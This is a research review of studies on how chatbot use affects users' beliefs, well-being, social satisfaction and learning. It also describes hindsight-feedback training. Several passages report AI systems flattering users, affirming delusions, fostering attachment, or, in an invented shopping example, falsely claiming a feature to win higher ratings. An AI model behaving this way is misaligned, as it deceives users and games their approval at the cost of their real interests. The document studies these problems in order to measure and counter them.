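In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people get tired of, but people can stay satisfied with something that did them no good, as many of the Cambridge-Somerville men did. OpenAI also promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when user tests look good. The episode offers little evidence about lasting harm, because OpenAI's two accounts give no figures on how users fared afterwards.

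### Which conversations users approve of

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied approval on a much larger scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. In others, it declared a partner "toxic", or wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. The researchers call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

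Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the AI's classifications were within one level of human ones, but the scale has only four levels.

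The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, values or actions. Some conversations also contained signs that this potential had been realised. Ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had apparently acted or made judgements against their own values.

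This difference arises because a rating can reflect a bad consequence only if the user has noticed it. The evidence that someone had acted against their values was often an expression of regret, for example after sending an AI-written message to a former partner, and people who regret following advice rate it badly. Most people who had adopted a false belief, by contrast, didn't know it was false.

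This doesn't show that the risky advice caused the high ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and many conversations never get a rating. People who want a firm opinion about their partner may be easier to please than people trying to fix a program. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. A high rating for a conversation with disempowerment potential may be deserved, since some people who ask what to say get a good suggestion.

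Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model (they call it a preference model) would encourage disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model did not discourage them, though it also did not favour them as strongly as users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest.

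The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone from one to the next. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes a hypothetical person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply may be acceptable on its own, but together they may make it harder for the person to consider another explanation. Researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether this happens.

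### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of AI advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of all participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

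Of those who had discussed a personal question, 75.6% reported following the advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group, since the chatbot made suggestions there too. Participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The 75.6% figure also covers everything from small changes to serious decisions, but more than 60% said they had followed advice that an AI grader rated high-stakes, so people seem to trust AI on more than trivial matters.

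The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal question scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. An evaluator who measured well-being only on the day would have concluded that personal advice was slightly worse than talking about hobbies, but the difference had nearly disappeared within three weeks. The trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because everyone talked to a chatbot.

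People who said they had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher out of five than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. But people in the hobby group who followed suggestions reported much the same benefit, so a company that surveyed only its advice users could mistake the difference for proof that the advice worked. Acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

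Harm to a few people may not show up in an average, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted participants whose symptoms of depression or anxiety got clearly worse or rose above a clinical threshold. About 6–8% did in each condition, with no sign of a difference between conditions. This is reassuring about a single conversation with a general group of adults, but less so about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one.

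### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

Participants in the British study got advice only once, but *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated exposure. It randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to no AI or to one of three versions of GPT-4o: one that supported whatever the user thought, one that was neutral, and one that challenged the user. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which people might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical support could do harm in such cases, so the effects may be larger than for everyday questions.

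After each conversation, people rated the sycophantic version as more understanding and helpful than the neutral one. They also felt better and intended more strongly to act on its advice. Over the three weeks, however, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 SD), though they spent no less time with other people. They also became more inclined to ask the AI for personal advice, and almost as likely to turn to it as to friends and family.

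Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI makes human company seem less satisfying by comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points out of 7. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13. If this explanation is right, people may have been judging their friendships by a higher standard without the friendships themselves having got worse.

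The evidence for this harm is tentative. Satisfaction with social contact was a planned exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility, how understood they felt by other people, or general emotional well-being. The 0.19-point difference is relative to neutral AI, so it doesn't show that people were less satisfied than they would have been without AI.

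In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. A company that picked a version by ratings or votes would have released the sycophantic one, although three weeks of conversations with it produced none of the wider benefits the researchers looked for.

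### Liking a companion less and missing it more

Some chatbots also act like friends. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this on 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal calculations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and tried to build a relationship with the user. The table shows how much higher people with a warm version scored than people with a cold one. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100.

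| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the first conversation was | +11 |
| How engaging the twentieth conversation was | +4 |
| How helpful conversations were | +0.2 |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD |

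The differences in helpfulness and in both kinds of health could easily be due to chance. The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank because people got used to them while slowly coming to like the cold ones. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations, as most do, would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month. Ratings of helpfulness hardly changed over the month, so early ratings are more misleading for some qualities than for others.

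The plausible effect on emotional health ranges from 0.05 SD worse to 0.05 SD better, so a month with a warm chatbot probably makes little difference to the average person. A few people could still be badly affected. If 2% of users got worse by 1 SD and everyone else stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD, which this trial could not have distinguished from chance.

Kirk and colleagues were more concerned about enjoyment declining while attachment grew. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less over the month but felt sadder when conversations ended. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person followed this pattern. The researchers see it as a possible early sign of dependence. But the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can feel sad when a month-long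 routine ends without depending on it.

The researchers also randomly assigned the topic. After a month, people who discussed emotional and personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. In a parallel study, other people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. They ended up about as well as those who had discussed personal matters every day, and worse than those who had discussed politics. This suggests that personal conversations failed to help rather than did harm, but the comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

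### Trials that found no effect, or a benefit

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The study's updated summary reports no significant effects of these assignments.

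404 Media reported that heavier daily use was linked to more loneliness and dependence, but this is weaker evidence because the trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. The null result doesn't show that chatbots have no effect, since the trial compared different ways of using one.

Personalisation has had small effects so far. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's questionnaire answers, and a third had neither. Whichever version people used, their views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mostly with repeated use. In the British advice trial, giving GPT-4o personal information raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6%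 to 77.7%. It also slightly improved well-being at the follow-up compared with impersonal advice, but not compared with talking about hobbies. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations affected neither its appeal nor its users' health.

The clearest benefits come from an app designed to improve well-being. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to receive Flourish, an app with an AI chatbot, or join a waiting list. The chatbot suggests short exercises, many away from the screen, such as complimenting someone. After six weeks, positive mood was 0.33 SD higher in the group with the app. These students also felt more resilient and had a stronger sense of belonging, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

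These results are encouraging but not yet strong. Students knew whether they had the app, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Apart from mood, most of the gains only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares. A trial comparing Flourish with another app, or with the same exercises without AI, would show whether the chatbot itself helps.

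Chatbots may compare even less favorably with human company. In a newsletter, Lila Metko describes a study by Li and colleagues that compared a supportive chatbot with a human peer. The chatbot lifted people's mood immediately, but contact with another person did more to reduce loneliness over time. Asking people how they felt right after a conversation would have missed that advantage.

### A year with AI companions

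One survey has followed users for about a year, but without random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. The follow-up lost 63% of the original sample, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

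The researchers conclude that sustained use predicts lower well-being, but the link is indirect. People who used the chatbot intensively at the start had about the same well-being a year later as other users, after adjusting for their initial well-being and their use at the one-year point. But they were more likely to be intensive users a year later, and intensive users at that point had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives a reduction of only about 0.03 SD for each SD of initial use. The statistics suggest that heavy users were less happy mainly because they spent less time with other people.

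Later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being all come from the second survey, so waiting a year doesn't show which changed first. Someone who became unhappy during the year may have seen friends less and turned to a chatbot for company, which would produce the same pattern. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary people's chatbot use at random or at least survey them several times during the year.

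### From weeks to years

The trials of advice and companionship lasted from five days to six weeks, long enough to show that users' immediate approval can favour a chatbot that is worse for them later, or at least has no lasting advantage. Because the trials assigned chatbots at random, we can attribute these differences to the chatbots with some confidence. But we can't calculate the effects after years from those measured after weeks.

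Kirk and colleagues' figures show why. The warm versions became less engaging by 0.17 points per conversation and the cold ones more engaging by 0.19, so the 11-point gap would close after about 30 conversations if both trends continued:

11 / (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 31

Extending the same lines over a year of weekdays would put the cold versions more than 80 points ahead on a 100-point scale, which is absurd. The trends must level off, but four weeks of data are too few to tell where. The small drop in social satisfaction with sycophantic AI could disappear as people get used to it, or it could grow, as the effect of Pandora's advertisements did for more than a year.

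Advice is also hard to evaluate because its effects depend on the particular decisions people make. Someone who leaves a bad job on a chatbot's recommendation may be anxious and short of money three weeks later but much better off after two years. Someone who puts off seeing a doctor may feel relieved for months before any harm appears. Questionnaires about mood and well-being will miss such consequences until they arrive, and averaging over thousands of people can hide them even then, because good advice to some offsets bad advice to others. An evaluator also needs to record outcomes specific to what people asked about, such as whether they found a better job or got a diagnosis.

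People also use chatbots differently in trials than they normally do. Paid participants talk to their chatbot on schedule, whereas ordinary users can give up after a day or talk for hours every night. Researchers may therefore learn a lot from a trial about the typical person but little about the heaviest users, who are probably most at risk. They can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that might harm them, so they will have to study such users partly through observational data.

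The models tested are also old. The British advice trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, Ibrahim and colleagues used a November 2024 version, and Llama-3.1-70B was already older than many of the models in use when it was tested. Newer models may give better advice but may also be more persuasive when wrong. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user. The average rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, towards the moderate level that had produced the most attachment in their trial.

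Longer trials would share another weakness, which is their reliance on self-reports. Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Researchers studying advice could ask for evidence of people's decisions, at least major ones such as a change of job. The British trial would have suited this well because it kept about 95% of its participants for the first few weeks. Researchers could survey them again after a year, ask those who had discussed their careers where they were working, and compare their answers with those of similar people in the hobby group.

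## AI help and later performance without it, 2024–2026

Skills are easier to test than the effects of advice, because a researcher can take the AI away and give everyone the same questions. Since 2024, researchers have done this with school pupils, university students, programmers and lawyers. To find out whether a skill lasts, they need a *delayed unaided test*, which people take without AI some time after learning, but most trials have tested people within minutes of removing the AI.

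### Better practice scores and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Random assignment determined whether pupils practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, with GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or without AI. In each 90-minute lesson, a teacher reviewed a topic and the pupils practised it, then took an exam in the same lesson without AI or notes.

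| | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

If pupils without AI averaged 50 points in the exam, for example, a 17% reduction would mean an average of 41.5 for the GPT Base group. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and then struggled without it. Those pupils didn't think they had learned less than the others.

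An evaluator judging by practice marks alone would have rightly preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but would also have thought both were far better than no AI. In the exam, GPT Tutor made no clear difference and GPT Base lowered marks.

### Giving up sooner

AI help may also make people less willing to work at a problem alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant while they worked on fractions or reading questions. The assistant had the correct solutions, so participants could ask it for the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve or skip.

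| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the top row is partly due to a design error. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by asking it for answers. In total, the exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers checked everyone's ability before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping became small enough to be due to chance.

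In that second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the comparison group, which never had AI. The 12% who had the assistant but said they ignored it solved 89%. Both they and the comparison group had practised without AI, so the assistant can't have caused the difference between them. The people who chose to work alone were probably more able or more motivated. People also chose whether to ask for hints or answers, so the same kind of selection could explain part of the gap between those two groups.

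Participants' pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so they lost nothing by skipping. People might give up less readily in an exam that counted. And because the test came immediately, the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts.

### A gain that remained after a week

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI, while the rest could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, 97% returned for a longer test and a new essay, again without help.

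| Measure | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|
| First essay, with AI allowed | +0.34 SD |
| Unaided test on the same day | +0.28 SD |
| Unaided test a week later | +0.21 SD |
| Unaided essay a week later | +0.24 SD |

On the later test, students who had been allowed AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50%. Both results from the second session narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes estimated the effect on the later test at 0.27 SD, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis.

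The delayed test, given a week later, was more trustworthy than the immediate one because nobody broke the rules on it. On the immediate test, students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted doing so, the effect on that test fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. A company that tests its users shortly after they have had AI open in another tab has the same problem.

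Based on the conversation logs, how students used AI seems to have mattered. Most used it to explain things, and they were still 0.24 SD ahead of the control group on the test a week later. Those who had AI write the essay for them scored 1.50 SD above the control group on that first essay, but 0.14 SD below it on an unaided essay a week later. Ranking students by the essay written with AI would therefore have put those who gained least at the top. But only about half a dozen students used AI only in this way, and they were not randomly assigned to do so.

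### Other trials with gains on the day

Other randomised trials have found benefits on tests taken soon after studying. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems and checks their understanding, with more than 300 college students. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in a microeconomics exam than students who used Google and YouTube without AI summaries. In a neuroscience exam, the difference could easily have been due to chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial did not test whether study mode works better than the ordinary version. OpenAI was also testing its own product and had not finished the analysis.

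Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use the tutor only after reading on their own scored 0.21 SD lower than those who could use it throughout.

The largest of these trials, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human tutors using results from 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Participants spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. On a new test straight afterwards, those with an AI tutor had improved about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, and almost exactly as much as those with a human tutor. But nobody spent the hour practising alone, so part of the gain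 may have come from the practice rather than the tutor.

### A university tries its own assistant

The University of Maryland wanted evidence before offering an AI course assistant to all its 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, researchers there randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in total. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports that final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower. Across all the courses, including some that could be compared only with similar courses, the gap in grades was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

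These effects are hard to believe, because hardly anyone used the assistant. The education researcher Brendan Bartanen points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so only once. If it had lowered the grades of its users and nobody else, the effect on each user would have been roughly

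−0.37 / 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

That is enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. (The calculation is approximate, since the 15% covers all the courses.)

The assistant could have affected other students if instructors changed their teaching because of it. A simpler possibility is that, by chance, more of the instructors with the assistant marked strictly or set fewer online activities. With 15 instructors in each group, a few unusual ones can make a large difference. Common exams, like those at the Air Force Academy, would have prevented differences in marking.

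The trial is also not good evidence about tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and at the end of term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer. Nearly three quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on a student's own work.

Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the lead researcher, Jing Liu, released a more encouraging study in the same month. It followed about 6,000 pupils in Arizona whose schools had an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins for a year. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Use of the tutor was not randomly assigned, so the pupils who used it more may have been keener to begin with.

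### Evidence from everyday use

Outside trials, students can use AI to finish early. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Their non-randomised study compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which were much harder to give to a chatbot.

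In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no clear change among ten-year-olds. The time students took on word problems didn't fall on a supervised placement test, so it is unlikely that they had simply become faster at them.

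On supervised tests of whether students remembered what they had studied, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60% right, their odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. A 25% reduction lowers the odds to 1.125, or about 53% right. The plausible range is wide, from a 2% to a 44% reduction, because this part of the study used only about 6,700 answers.

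On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could plausibly explain both this rise and the fall on supervised tests, but the two changes could have different causes. The rise shows that students were probably using AI during unsupervised tests. The fall could still be due to something else, such as a decline in reading skills that made word problems harder. That decline would have to begin at about the time of ChatGPT's release, so this explanation is less plausible but still possible.

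Skilled professionals may lose ability too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that experienced doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might account for some of the drop. If the AI did cause the drop, a hospital that measured only examinations with AI would have missed it.

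### Why the results differ

The studies differ most clearly in whether AI replaced the learner's effort or supported it. At Middlebury, students with and without AI both worked for about 33 minutes, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. On ALEKS, students finished sooner with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that fits both results. Pupils who used AI and finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while AI users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI scored as well as they did.

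Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. Steering learners away from ready-made answers and towards explanations or their own notes raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four of them, and made no clear difference in the other two.

But withholding answers is not always better. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Cao and colleagues in which 199 US college students got feedback from GPT-5. Some received the answer and an explanation at once, while others got encouragement and hints first. The hints made students work harder and feel more independent, but those students scored lower on the test afterwards. These hints may have helped less than those in the Turkish trial because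 the AI made them up, whereas the Turkish hints came from teachers who knew the course.

The effect may also depend on what people already know. In a trial by Autor and colleagues, also cited by Contractor and Reyes, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools did substantially worse on a test taken without AI. Perhaps experts can learn from a good draft because they can see why it is good.

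A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group did. An AI tutor should easily beat an hour of unrelated videos, but improving on a good textbook or a lively class is harder. Walker and colleagues list several trials in which AI tutors did no better than ordinary study materials or practice websites. A school that already has good materials should therefore expect smaller gains than the headline figures.

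### The overall balance

Walker and colleagues at Stanford searched a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 that could support causal conclusions. They conclude that AI looks more promising when students use it to understand something than when it does the work for them, but that neither use has consistent effects. Most of the recent studies took place in universities, so they provide less evidence about schools.

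The economist David Deming, who earlier compared siblings to study Head Start, is more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counts 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, 16 mixed or null ones and 10 negative ones, which is better than he had expected. Deming thinks hidden disappointing results aren't a serious problem, because 9 of the 14 studies that had registered their plans in advance were also positive. But 14 studies are too few to settle the matter, since the true share of positive results could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 87%.

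Counting positive studies also treats a test after five minutes like a test after a month. Averaging their results has the same problem, and many such averages are unreliable anyway. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of meta-analyses on AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws in them that peer review had missed. Contractor and Reyes's own average of 14 experiments is a more modest 0.19 SD.

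### Which early signals matched later results

Few trials measured the same people both early and late. The table shows five that allow some comparison. Three of them need a brief introduction:

- Heldreth and colleagues gave 58 US high school students either an interactive AI textbook or an ordinary digital one.
- Gardella and colleagues had 22 programmers work with an AI coding assistant or a human partner, then repeat the tasks alone about a week later.
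- Barcaui had Brazilian undergraduates prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later.

All five trials were randomised. A dash means that the trial provides no clear comparison.

| Trial | Experience with AI | Work done with AI | Unaided test the same day | Later unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Pupils saw no loss of learning | Better | Worse | — |
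| Contractor and Reyes | More enjoyable | Better | Better | Probably better after a week |
| Heldreth | Better | — | Better | Better after 3–7 days |
| Gardella | Less work, but less pleasant than a partner | Better | — | No better after a week |
| Barcaui | — | Faster | — | Worse after 45 days |

Satisfaction was a poor guide to learning because it was usually high however much people learned. Walker and colleagues found several trials in which students liked the AI, or found the work easier with it, but learned no more. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a university teacher compared a class that could use AI for a semester with one that couldn't. The students with AI reported more confidence and engagement but did no better on supervised exams. Even where AI did help, students misjudged how much. Middlebury students who had not had AI thought it would have raised their later scores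 by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect.

Scores for work done with AI failed for the same reason. They rose in nearly every trial that measured them, so they didn't show which tools taught people something and which did the work for them. Experts' judgements were not much better. In the GRE trial, experts gave low scores to the lesson plans and teaching methods of some AI tutors that helped students as much as human tutors did.

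Effort is more promising, but the evidence is limited. *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) followed 89 US students in a statistics course for seven weeks. All of them began with the same AI-assisted lesson and took a test. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to one of three kinds of AI practice and used the chat logs to rate how seriously they worked.

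| Practice with AI | Rated effort (0–1) | Final test (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions adapted to earlier answers | 0.85 | 78 |
| A fixed series of questions | 0.74 | 75 |
| Students asked whatever they liked | 0.49 | 67 |

Ranking the three methods by student effort gave the same order as ranking them by final test scores, although only the gap between the top and bottom groups was statistically clear. A student's early test score barely predicted their final score. But the effort ratings may partly reflect the instructions, because a student who has to answer questions will look busier in the logs than one who only asks them. Effort can also be misleading, as it was for the students who worked harder with GPT-5's hints and learned less.

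The unaided test on the same day has the best record so far. Its result was in the same direction as the later test's in both trials that measured the two, Contractor and Reyes's and Heldreth's. These are only two trials, and both found gains, so they don't show whether an early test would identify a tool whose benefit soon disappears. A study by Oreopoulos and colleagues, who added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for US middle schools, gives some reason to doubt that it would. The tutor produced a gain on practised material when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly, but no significant overall gain on a delayed test. Rereading had also looked better only on the immediate test.

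### The longest follow-ups

Of these trials, Barcaui's had the longest gap between AI help and an unaided test, at 45 days. The students who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5% on that test, compared with 68.5% for the others. Akgun and Toker's seven weeks are slightly longer, but students in every group kept practising with AI during that time. Chung and colleagues also gave AI to both groups in a five-month trial in Taiwan. All 770 high school students used the same AI tutor for a Python course, with practice problems either in an order adapted to each student or in a fixed order. Adapting the order raised scores on an unaided certification exam by 0.15 SD. The ALEKS records cover almost three years after ChatGPT's release, but they compare different students over time rather than following the same ones.

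None of the randomised trials tested people a year after they had used AI, and none used exam records from later courses, as Carrell and West did.

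## Asking for the rating after the consequences, 2025–2026

The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, but they might have rated the tool differently after seeing their exam marks. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating that a user gives after seeing what followed from an interaction. There are two main proposals for collecting such ratings. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences with a computer model, so nobody has to wait for them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues wait for real events and then ask users again.

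### How a chatbot can raise a forecast without helping

The method of Liang and colleagues, which they first released in January 2025, starts from what happens to a user after the conversation. Let r₀ be the benefit at the first step afterwards, r₁ the benefit at the next step, and so on for N more steps. The user's true utility is

U = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + … + γᴺ × r_N

where γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that makes later benefits count for less. A rater at the end of the conversation hasn't seen any of these benefits and can only guess the total. The method distinguishes two guesses:

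- The *foresight value* is the average utility the rater expects, given what the rater believes after the conversation.
- The *hindsight value* is the average utility that a separate simulator expects, given what the simulator knows about the world.

In both cases the conversation influences what the user decides to do, but either the rater or a simulator predicts where that decision leads. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the rater too optimistic, but it can't bias the simulator this way as long as the simulator forecasts the outcome without reading the conversation.

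In an invented example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 20% chance that one model has it. Buying a suitable television is worth +1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. A shopper who is falsely told that the model has 8K, and believes it, is 95% sure of getting 8K.

| Chatbot's answer | Shopper's decision | Foresight value | True average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
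| "Probably not" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, it has 8K" | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90 | 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 |

Raters asked at the end of the conversation would prefer the false answer. If they first saw how the purchase turned out, most who had heard the false answer would be disappointed.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a rating based on N steps of hindsight gets closer to an ideal rating as N grows. The share of the possible difference in utility that remains unseen is at most γ^(N+1). With weekly steps and γ = 0.9, a year of hindsight leaves less than half a percent unseen. With γ = 0.99, which gives later consequences more weight, it leaves up to 59%. The guarantee is therefore weaker when late consequences matter more, as they do in a pupil's education.

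### Training a shopping assistant

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers on products such as televisions and laptops. Each customer had three options and one essential requirement. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customer had to ask. Training took four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two stores and decides what to buy, if anything.
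2. The simulator shows whether the chosen product meets the requirement.
3. The customer says which store gave better service.
4. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce more conversations like the preferred ones.

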